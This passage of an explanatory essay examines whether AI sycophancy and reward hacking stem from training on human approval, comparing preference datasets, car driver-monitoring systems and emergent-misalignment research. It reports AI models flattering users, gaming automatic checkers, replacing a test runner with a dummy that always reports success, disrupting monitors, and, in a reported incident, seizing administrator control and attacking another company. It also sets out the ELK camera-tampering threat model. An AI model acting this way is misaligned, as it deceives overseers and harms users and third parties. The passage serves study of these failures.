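In the two datasets with the larger gaps, the people who judged the replies also wrote the prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how HH-RLHF's crowdworkers wrote messages to a model and then chose between two replies.

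Community Alignment differs from the other two datasets in too many ways to isolate the effect of authorship. Its designers wanted to study diverse values, which may have encouraged annotators to judge differently. Also, a single model wrote the candidate replies together, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), so they may have differed less in how far they agreed with the user. Ties were indeed more common, but they don't explain the whole difference. Without ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 59% of the time in each of the other two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment.

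The author-coupled datasets also differ from each other. When the user's claim about morals or a personal conflict was invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. One possible reason is that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were paid to start conversations, often had no stake in the opinions they typed, while visitors to Chatbot Arena are more likely to bring questions they care about. Anthropic had also told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful. If the difference in stake explains the result, the gap depends on whether the rater holds the belief, and writing the prompt is only a rough sign of that.

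A proper test would show the same prompts and answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants always took the user's place, so nobody rated the replies as an outsider.

A chatbot can learn to flatter the person it is talking to even if strangers supply all the approval. Raters who reward agreement with whoever wrote the prompt teach it to agree with the current user, and any information about that user then helps it do so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questionable claims with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user who made them. Placing the profile directly before the claim raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.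 A profile of a different person made little difference.

The models were not learning from anyone's reaction during this experiment, so they had learned to use the profile earlier. The experiment can't separate the effects of paid raters, user feedback and imitation of human text. It does show that removing the user's thumbs-up button would not stop an existing model from adapting its agreement to the user.

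### Approval that somebody has stored

A developer can train a chatbot directly on a file of raters' old comparisons between answers, making the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Nobody judges the new chatbot's replies, but if the raters liked flattery, the chatbot will still learn to flatter.

The evidence on how much flattery such files contain is mixed. In all three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, people leaned towards agreeable answers when the user's factual claim was valid, as good raters should. The lean was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That conclusion seems fair for Community Alignment, but less so for Chatbot Arena, given the 23-point lean towards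 agreeing with users who were wrong about morals or personal conflicts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that preferences can also teach sycophancy when the raters are fairly honest. For example, in a stored set where 80% of users' claims are true, raters might choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. They would then choose agreement in 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of all comparisons, so a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones would reward agreement everywhere. At β = 1, a chatbot that initially agreed with 30% of false claims would agree with 50% of them after training, even though the raters usually preferred corrections of those claims. A better reward model, or a set with more false claims, would reduce the problem. The researchers graded existing choices and did not train models on them, so nobody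 knows how much this happens in practice.

A stored set of ratings is no longer fixed once someone adds to it. Williams and colleagues write that developers are interested in feedback from users as well as paid annotators because it is free, can make the product more popular, and could make replies better suited to each person. If a developer keeps adding ratings of the latest chatbot and retraining on them, the set gradually fills with reactions to the chatbot's own replies, and the training signal again depends on the chatbot's output.

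### Drivers who dismiss warnings

Carmakers receive approval and disapproval whether or not they ask for it. In *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 American owners of cars with a camera that watches for distraction and drowsiness, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit. Most owners were content. 87% usually drove with the monitor on, and 70% wanted it again. But only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and most respondents were over 60, so they may not be typical.

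Of the owners who had received a drowsiness alert in the previous 30 days, 81% said the system had alerted them when they weren't drowsy, and 12% said it had alerted them when they were about to fall asleep. Drivers can easily be mistaken about whether an alert was false, as the answers on distraction show. Owners were asked what they had been doing when the car alerted them even though, by their own account, they weren't distracted. The 52% who said they had been changing lanes had a fair complaint, but 37% said they had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, and 6% had been looking at things like scenery or billboards. A detector trained on these complaints would learn to ignore some real distractions.

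Drivers complain far less about missed warnings. Only 9% thought the system had failed to alert them when it could have. This may mean that the system misses little, as Cox and colleagues infer, but a driver who is nodding off or looking at a phone would also have trouble noticing that an alarm hadn't sounded. The silent monitor in the earlier example won approval for the same reason.

Drivers can also switch the monitor off. Among the Subaru owners, 4% had done so in their profile settings, most often because of too many alerts. The figure appears to be higher in the UK. In a January 2025 survey of 1,584 car owners by the consumer organisation Which?, reported by Passingham in *Is technology ruining new cars?*, 32% turned attention or drowsiness monitoring off at least some of the time. That includes people who do it occasionally, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Smy, in *Australian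 drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows*, reports that almost one in five Australian drivers in an insurer's survey had turned off some driver-assistance feature, though most often lane-keeping.

Highways News' *UK drivers likely to shut off 'intrusive' EU-mandated features* describes a test of six new cars by the magazine *What Car?*. The magazine judged half of the cars' driver monitors intrusive enough that drivers would probably disable them. Leapmotor's and MG's gave the most false distraction alerts, while Mazda's worked well. All six were built to meet the same EU rules, so at least some of the annoyance comes from poor engineering, and drivers are right to complain about it.

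Makers do respond to complaints. In July 2024, Mitsubishi's Australian branch changed the monitor in its Triton pickup after feedback from customers, dealers and journalists (Brogan, 2024, *Mitsubishi Triton receives DMS update*). According to Mitsubishi Motors' *Driver Monitoring System enhancements for All-New Triton*, the new software was less sensitive to certain natural movements and came on only at a higher speed. Complaints continued, and *Mitsubishi updates troubled safety tech for Outlander and Triton, more fixes coming* (Davies) describes a further reduction in sensitivity for 2026 models and a quicker way to turn the camera off.

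A Tesla customer complained on X about the monitor that watches drivers while the company's Full Self-Driving software is steering. Singh, in *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9*, reports that Elon Musk replied "You're right" and that Tesla relaxed the monitor a few days later. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*, Musk had already called the monitor too sensitive and said it often led people to switch the software off for minor tasks. If so, a stricter monitor could leave drivers with less assistance while they do those tasks. Electrek took a later remark by Musk to mean that Tesla was relaxing the monitor in some traffic for drivers looking at their phones. Fortune (2025) pointed out that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state.

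In these cases, people at the company changed the software after hearing complaints. No carmaker appears to have documented retraining a detector on data about which warnings drivers dismissed. Approval still affects what the car does, because the maker reduces warnings when customers object. But a maker that only adjusts a threshold can't train the car to flatter drivers, and the car must still pass outside tests. Mitsubishi said that its first update preserved the Triton's five-star safety rating. Such tests may still let makers reduce warnings considerably, as the EU's lenient limit on missed drowsy episodes does.

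Retraining on dismissals could do more damage than adjusting a threshold. Suppose a pattern of blinks has set off 1,000 warnings, and the driver was drowsy in 600 of those cases. Drivers dismiss half of the correct warnings and 90% of the false ones. If engineers label every dismissed warning "alert" and every other warning "drowsy", 300 correct warnings and 40 false ones will be labeled "drowsy", and the retrained detector will give the pattern a 34% chance of drowsiness instead of 60%. If the car warns at 50%, it will stop warning drivers who show this pattern.

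The detector then can't recover, because drivers can't dismiss or accept a warning that the car doesn't give. Each retraining can therefore remove warnings but not restore them. Engineers could avoid this by having observers label a random sample of video from periods when the car gave no warning, which would bring back fixed external labels for the cases that drivers' reactions don't cover.

### A classifier as another system's reward

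An engineer can train a classifier on fixed labels and then use its output as the reward for a second system. If the second system's actions affect the person the classifier monitors, the reward depends on those actions, even though the classifier's training labels did not.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an ambitious version of this in *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001). Relatively simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into much more intelligent machines as their basic values, with positive rewards when people were happy and negative rewards when people were unhappy.

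Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a classifier trained on smiling people might also label a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling person. A superintelligent machine might then earn the most reward by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a classifier that rejects these pictures. Yudkowsky replied that the training examples don't determine how a classifier will label things unlike any of them.

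Hibbard is probably right that better classifiers would rule out the smiley faces. But even with a perfect recogniser of human smiles, a machine could make real people smile by drugging or flattering them. The classifier would identify those smiles correctly, so the fault would lie in the decision to reward smiles.

Training could also teach an in-car assistant to exploit a drowsiness detector's errors. A detector built by Massoz and colleagues classified 95% of alert moments and 26% of drowsy moments as alert. Suppose a carmaker rewards the assistant whenever this detector outputs "alert". If the assistant persuades half of all drowsy drivers to stop for a rest that restores them, it is rewarded 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 26% = 60.5% of the time. If it instead blows cold air at them, which leaves them drowsy but opens their eyes wide enough for the detector to classify them as alert 70% of the time,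 it is rewarded 70% of the time. Training would favour the cold air, even though the labels were fixed and the reward did not depend on drivers' approval.

Researchers have trained real systems on facial reactions, with more benign results. In *Learning via Social Awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) recorded people's expressions as they looked at computer-generated sketches, then adjusted the model to draw sketches that should produce more positive expressions. People rated the new sketches more highly and reacted to them more positively. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to infer from observers' faces how well an agent was performing a task, and used live reactions to improve the agent's behaviour. A sketching program can do little to make people smile except draw something they like,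 so these experiments are weak evidence of what a chatbot would learn from a camera pointed at its user.

McDuff and Kapoor (2019) came closer to driver monitoring in *Visceral Machines*. They measured people's pulse responses in a driving simulator, trained a network to predict those responses from the view of the road, and used the predictions as an extra reward for a simulated car learning to drive. The car had fewer collisions while it learned. The reward came from the network's predictions and not from a person in the car, so the car could not influence anyone's pulse and could only have exploited errors in the network.

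A language model that scores answers against written criteria can also replace human approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, on such scores. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to lead a judge applying them to favour sycophancy, and had another model write the criteria. The criteria for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, chatbots trained on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for chatbots trained on criteria that emphasised their opposites. The gap was only 0.3 percentage points after ten steps.

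A three-point gap is small, especially since the researchers chose values likely to produce one. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, this training made the chatbots somewhat more sycophantic even though all the judgements of their answers came from software applying a written standard, with no human ratings.

### Drivers who learn to satisfy the monitor

A driver can also adapt to the monitor. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot controls speed and steering, but the driver is supposed to stay attentive. At the time, Tesla checked this with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel rather than with a learned classifier. If the sensor registered nothing for a while, the car displayed a message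 and a flashing light, then added beeps, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of first reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on. The rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. A carmaker that looked only at escalated alerts would have concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive.

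The video suggested the opposite. The researchers compared what drivers did during first reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them. From the first week to the fourth, the share of this time that drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares they spent looking away from the road and on activities such as using a phone each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before they had to respond.

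Drivers stopped 66% of all reminders just by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee. In about half of the cases with usable video, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before the first reminder appeared, but the sensor missed it because they weren't turning the wheel hard enough.

The percentages are uncertain because the study had only 14 drivers and 72 escalated alerts. One driver also caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers did not measure attention over whole trips, so drivers could have been less attentive around reminders without being less attentive overall. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) also describes a study of 29 people driving a Volvo with partial automation. Two of the three groups became more distracted with the system on in the second half of the month, while the third, which had the latest software, was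 heavily distracted throughout. This kind of adaptation seems common but not inevitable.

In the Tesla study, the drivers were learning, and the sensor scored them. The monitor had not learned anything and nobody's approval was involved, but the drivers still found an easy way to pass the check, much as the chatbots did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Training on human approval is therefore only one way to get behaviour that satisfies a check without achieving its purpose.

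The drivers' adaptation could also spoil the labels for a learned monitor. Suppose an engineer used the steering-force records from these cars to label periods of driving as attentive or inattentive. The labels would look fixed because the new monitor had no part in producing them, but the old monitor had already influenced how the drivers behaved. A driver who read a message while nudging the wheel with a knee would be labeled attentive in the training data.

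## What goes wrong in learned systems without an approval signal

If the danger depended on training with human approval, a model trained without it would still make mistakes, but it would not flatter users, give malicious advice or cheat on its work. Finished chatbots are poorly suited to testing this because nearly all have had some approval training. Researchers can examine a model before that training, or add a training stage that uses a different signal and compare the result with a control model.

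### Sycophancy in models that imitate text

A base model has only learned to predict text. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models already agreed with the opinions users stated, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the tests for *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), two OpenAI base models sided with the user about 53% and 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

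Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, some of them base models and some taken from later stages of training. In the first test, they put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the model's probabilities:

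gap = ln *p*(model's own answer) − ln *p*(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The suggested answer can replace the model's original answer only if the push toward it is at least as large as the original gap between the two. A push of 3 can overcome a gap of 2 but not a gap of 5, so a model may look less sycophantic simply because it is more confident in all its answers.

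Every base model shifted its answers towards the suggested option, and shifted them further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. But mentioning an option without recommending it ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of the professor's suggestion. Much of the apparent deference is therefore a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared, which can hardly be called sycophancy.

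The second behaviour is closer to what people complain about. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up more of its correct answers, and the released models usually gave up more than half on the fifth of questions where they had been least sure. This change was already present after supervised training on example conversations, before any training on preferences, which counts against the approval explanation. In the Tülu-3 family, the supervised version gave way most often and preference training reduced the fault, but in OLMo-2 the fault grew at every stage.

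Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 saved versions. Each test began with a short moral story, such as one about somebody who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, then measured how much more often the model dropped it after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, the difference was 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 59 points 2,000 steps into the next stage, when the developers had introduced text in the style of instructions and replies. In Apertus 8B, the difference stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 points to 27. Across the lineages, all training after the base model changed the difference by a median of only 11 points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

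Huang and Cai found capitulation in most base models and Yao and colleagues found little, possibly because models abandon a planted verdict more easily than their own answer. Developers of newer models also mix assistant-style text into pretraining, so "base" no longer means quite what it did in 2022. Either way, a model can learn from fixed text to give in to people. Preference training seems to have more influence on which questions a model gives in on. In Tülu-3 8B, the version saved after preference training predicted the released model's pattern far better than a sibling from the same base did, though a version saved so late in training was likely to resemble the released model anyway.

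### Warm replies

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, produced sycophancy with fixed labels. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, telling it not to change the facts. They then fine-tuned five chatbots, training them a little further to reproduce the warm replies. Nobody judged the chatbots' own replies during this training.

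The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong on tests of trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was about as large when the user mentioned being sad.

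The study had good controls. When two of the models were fine-tuned on cold, businesslike versions of the same conversations, their error rates fell by as much as 13 points and rose by no more than 3, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored lower on one of them.

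Human approval could still have influenced the results indirectly. The five models were already finished chatbots, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly on approval, wrote the warm replies. Ibrahim and colleagues mention two possible sources of the effect: raters who reward warmth over accuracy, and ordinary human writing, in which people soften hard truths to keep the peace. When they told two of the original models to be warm, without extra training, errors rose in a similar though weaker and less consistent way, so the models must already have associated warmth with going along with people. Fine-tuning a base model on warm letters written before chatbots existed would help show where that association came from.

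For practical purposes, sycophancy can come from fixed examples. One could still attribute it to approval by counting any text written to please someone as an approval signal, but that definition covers a large share of everything people have written and leaves a developer with nothing to remove.

### Narrow bad examples and broad misbehaviour

Training on fixed examples can also cause much worse failures. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind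 of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

One control dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that this was because giving users insecure code they hadn't asked for implies a malicious assistant, while giving it to a teacher who requested it doesn't.

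Dubiński and colleagues later got misaligned answers from the second control by putting the test questions inside a request that resembled the training data, with a line about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave such answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did. Models trained on secure code had rates near zero in both settings, so the main comparison still holds.

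Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Wrong advice in any one subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and correct advice on the same questions did not. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. (That version had still been trained against a reward model, so it doesn't show what would happen in a model with no history of approval.)

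They also looked inside the network and found that one pattern of activity, which they call a "toxic persona", became stronger in all the misaligned models. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made that model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The tool they used to find such patterns was trained on pretraining text, so the model probably learned this persona during pretraining, before it was trained on bad car advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training, even in the pretrained model, partly predicts which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards.

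The remedies are less reassuring than they first looked. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a couple of hundred good examples suppressed the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples from the start, with insecure code as 20% of the data, then asked ordinary questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the instruction but less than 0.4% of the time without it, so a developer who ran only the usual tests could have released the model without noticing the problem.

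All this came from fixed labels, the same kind of signal that a drowsiness detector learns from, so a system can fail seriously without an approval signal. Few developers would train on a file full of sabotaged code, though, and OpenAI's researchers found that bad advice written by real people caused broad misalignment only under certain conditions. A fault in the detector can affect only its judgments of drowsiness. If an engineer labelled every sleepy driver with glasses "alert", the detector would miss drowsiness in drivers with glasses and perhaps in a few who looked like them, but it could not start giving dangerous medical advice.

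### Cheating on automatic checks

Developers increasingly train chatbots by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the ones it accepts. The reward depends on the model's output but doesn't require human approval. A model that earns this reward without doing the intended task is reward hacking.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment, in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle described some trains and asked for a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the rest, for example that eastbound trains carry a red car. Instead of giving a rule, some models listed the answers (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on). A checker that only compares the answers with the right labels accepts this. To detect it, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same output again, because only a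 real rule still works when the names change.

GPT-5 and other models trained with automatic checks used the trick repeatedly, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had been trained on approval but not with RLVR, never did. Those models differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model that differed only in the checker. With the weak checker, the gap between apparent and real success opened midway through training and kept widening, while with the checker that renamed the trains, it stayed near zero. Both copies learned from rewards that did not depend on human approval. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle, but it is hard to think of another explanation for the difference between the copies.

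In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on the company's own coding tasks after telling it, through prompts or invented documents, about ways to cheat. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research among the results. RLHF removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so training on human approval was only a partial remedy here. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better, which fits the idea that a model generalises from what its behaviour implies about its character.

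Later attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained some of them on about 70,000 invented documents that described three ways to cheat, then on programming problems where those cheats worked. As a control, they ran the same training with the cheats disabled.

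Cheating appeared in most runs, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, but nearly all of that came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model became clearly more misaligned than its control, while the comparison was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter model because its control had also become more misaligned. In two of the four models, training on the documents increased misalignment before reinforcement learning began, so fixed text, not the reward, caused some of the misalignment.

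In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) left out the documents and trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a varied set of coding tasks. The models found many of their own ways to cheat. When GPT-OSS could not alter the tests, it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. Yet on the same six kinds of misalignment test, both models scored about zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Repeatedly telling a model during training that cheating was evil did not change this.

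Both models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on fixed bad examples. So in these two models, training on fixed labels caused broader misalignment than training on a reward the model could game. The tests may have missed misbehaviour that appears only in prompts resembling the training tasks, and longer training might have produced a different result. A commenter on their post says that earlier private attempts to get broad misalignment from cheating failed and went unpublished. If so, the published results overstate how often cheating leads to broad misalignment.

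Cheating can be dangerous even if it never turns into general malice. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from AI, describes an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. For more than two months, models exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then patched the holes and continued training. Days later the models found another way in, reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. This is not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI's models are also trained on approval, but it is hard to see how the attack could have won anyone's approval.

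### Rewarding outcomes

These cases suggest a third explanation, that the added risk comes from rewarding a system for results. People or programs have to judge those results by one of many possible checks, such as human approval, and training favours whatever passes the check.

The mathematics of RLHF supports this, because the best policy weights each output by e^(β*r*) whatever *r* measures. Take a reward of 1 for any program that passes its tests and 0 for any other, with β = 5, so that passing multiplies an attempt's weight by about 148. In this invented example, the starting model cheats in 1% of its attempts at both an easier and a harder task:

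| Kind of attempt | Easier task, before | After | Harder task, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 10% | 86.2% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| Cheats and passes | 1% | 8.6% | 1% | 56.6% |
| Fails the tests | 89% | 5.2% | 98.9% | 37.7% |

Training never changes the ratio of cheating to honest success, since both earn the same reward. Honest solutions started out ten times as common as cheating on the easier task, so the model ended up fairly honest, but they started out only a tenth as common on the harder task, where the model mostly cheated. Helff and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with models taking 40 shortcuts on the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 on the harder half.

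The example may also settle part of a dispute. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts in the literature, one in which models inherit any cheating from the base model and another in which reinforcement learning amplifies it. Both can be right, because a cheat needs a starting probability above zero before reinforcement learning can amplify it, and one that starts at just 1% can take over. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the supervised examples contained a trace of cheating that reinforcement learning magnified and carried over to other coding tests.

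Rewarding outcomes doesn't always lead to gaming, though. Helff and colleagues' second checker also rewarded outcomes, and no model gamed it. Nor could a drowsiness detector game a reward for matching an observer's stored ratings. Rewarding outcomes is dangerous to the extent that a system can produce outputs that pass the check without serving the check's purpose. Approval is special in one respect, which is that it can reward a system for pleasing or misleading people, whereas a test suite can reward it for exploiting flaws in a program.

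Rogero also applies the term "reward hacking" to fixed labels. His example is a study by Zech and colleagues in which networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases. They did much worse on scans from elsewhere. But this seems to be a different fault. The networks learned a pattern that held in their data, much as a detector may learn that darkness goes with sleepiness, rather than trying out answers and discovering that one fooled the scorer. Better data would remove the fault.

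### Predicting the labeller

A person's opinion may still set the target even when a system has fixed labels and no reward to game. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A second program uses the model to search for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that the footage looks fine while something terrible happens. The predictor may well contain the information that the footage is false, and the problem is how to extract it.

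An obvious method is to train a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People supply the training answers for situations they understand. Two very different reporters could fit those answers. The direct translator reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would answer. They have the same training loss if the labeller got every example right, but the simulator has the lower loss if the labeller was sometimes fooled. *ELK prize results*, also from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses cases in which the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, so a preference for simple models would favour the simulator.

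This is an argument about what training permits, and no experiment here shows a large model doing it. For a detector trained on observer ratings, however, the conclusion follows directly from the loss. The ideal output for a stretch of video *v* is the share of "drowsy" labels:

P(rated drowsy | *v*) = P(rated drowsy | drowsy, *v*) P(drowsy | *v*) + P(rated drowsy | alert, *v*) P(alert | *v*)

If 60% of drivers with a certain appearance are drowsy, and observers label 70% of those drivers and 20% of the alert ones as drowsy, a detector trained on these labels learns to output 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, although the true rate is 0.60. The detector is a human simulator because it is trained to predict the observers' labels, so it also reproduces their bias about night driving.

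A narrow classifier's errors are usually about as large as the mistakes of the observers who labeled its training data. Its input is the same face the observers saw, and it has no further information about the driver that training could teach it to withhold. Engineers can check its output against measurements that don't depend on the observers, such as reaction times. The classifier also doesn't control what the driver does next, so the situations it classifies are not selected for being misleading.

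A general model can lack all three protections. It may contain information its labellers lack, about questions nobody can check by other means. Selection is probably the worst of the three problems. Suppose 1% of possible plans tamper with the cameras, and tampered footage looks better than any honest footage. A reporter that accepts tampered footage as real is still right about 99% of random plans. But a search for the best-looking result among 500 random plans has a 99.3% chance of including at least one that tampers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and it will then choose a tampering plan. An error rate that would be excellent in a drowsiness detector therefore leads to almost certain failure under search. The in-car assistant described earlier, which learned to blow cold air at drivers, exploited its detector in the same way.

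### How much breadth and ability explain

Controlled comparisons suggest that the danger of chatbots depends on what their training rewards, not just on their breadth and capability. Helff and colleagues compared two copies of a model with the same breadth and starting ability, and only one learned to cheat. GPT-4o was trained on correct car advice in one experiment and on wrong car advice in another, and only the wrong advice made it malicious.

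How much harm a fault in training can do depends on how broad the system's abilities are. Rogero recalls an early game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect power-ups and never finished the race. It had the same kind of flawed reward as a coding model that fakes its tests, and it exploited the flaw just as thoroughly, but it endangered nobody because it could only steer a virtual boat. Breadth also matters for systems trained on fixed labels. Emergent misalignment seems to depend on the characters a model learns from reading a large part of what people have written, and a network trained only on images of eyelids has not learned any.

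The evidence on ability is more mixed. When Helff and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, the number of shortcuts it took rose from 0 to 32 to 84. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable policies exploited a badly specified reward more, with sudden jumps. But Rogero's survey of recent coding benchmarks finds no consistent trend. Two of them show more cheating from more capable models, each with one developer's models as an exception, and a third shows less. In the UK institute's experiments, some of the worst results came from the smallest model. Sycophancy doesn't track size closely either, since Yao and colleagues found that suggestions swayed models of 70 billion parameters about as much as models of 7 billion.

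Ability seems to make more difference to what a model does when it cheats. A weak model lists trains, while a strong one can take over a company's software and break into another company. Breadth and ability therefore probably explain most of the difference in how much harm a system can do, because even a detector with the worst possible training signal can do little except stay silent or sound too often. They explain much less about why a model flatters its user in one case and fakes a test result in another, which depends on what its training data and checks happened to favour.

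## Whether fixed training data would keep a far more capable predictor safe

A drowsiness detector trained on fixed labels gains nothing by pleasing the driver, but it can also do very little. If the drive to please comes from the training signal, a system trained only to match fixed data could be as capable as any chatbot and still lack that drive. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is trying to build such a system at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. LawZero calls the design Scientist AI, and the most detailed case for it is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

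The central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement in ordinary language and outputs the probability that it is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05. The training target is the Bayesian posterior. Developers start with a prior that assigns a probability to every possible causal account of the world and favours shorter ones. Each account then gains or loses probability according to how well it explains a fixed dataset. The prior and the dataset together determine exactly one correct answer to every question, and the loss is zero only when the network answers every question correctly.

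Bengio and colleagues blame imitation as well as training for approval for the faults of current systems. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Bengio describes most AI as trained "to act like us, to imitate, to please". Imitation is a problem even when the data are fixed. The base models, for example, learned from text to give in to users. Scientist AI therefore needs one safeguard against rewards for influencing people and another against copying them.

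### Training that ignores consequences

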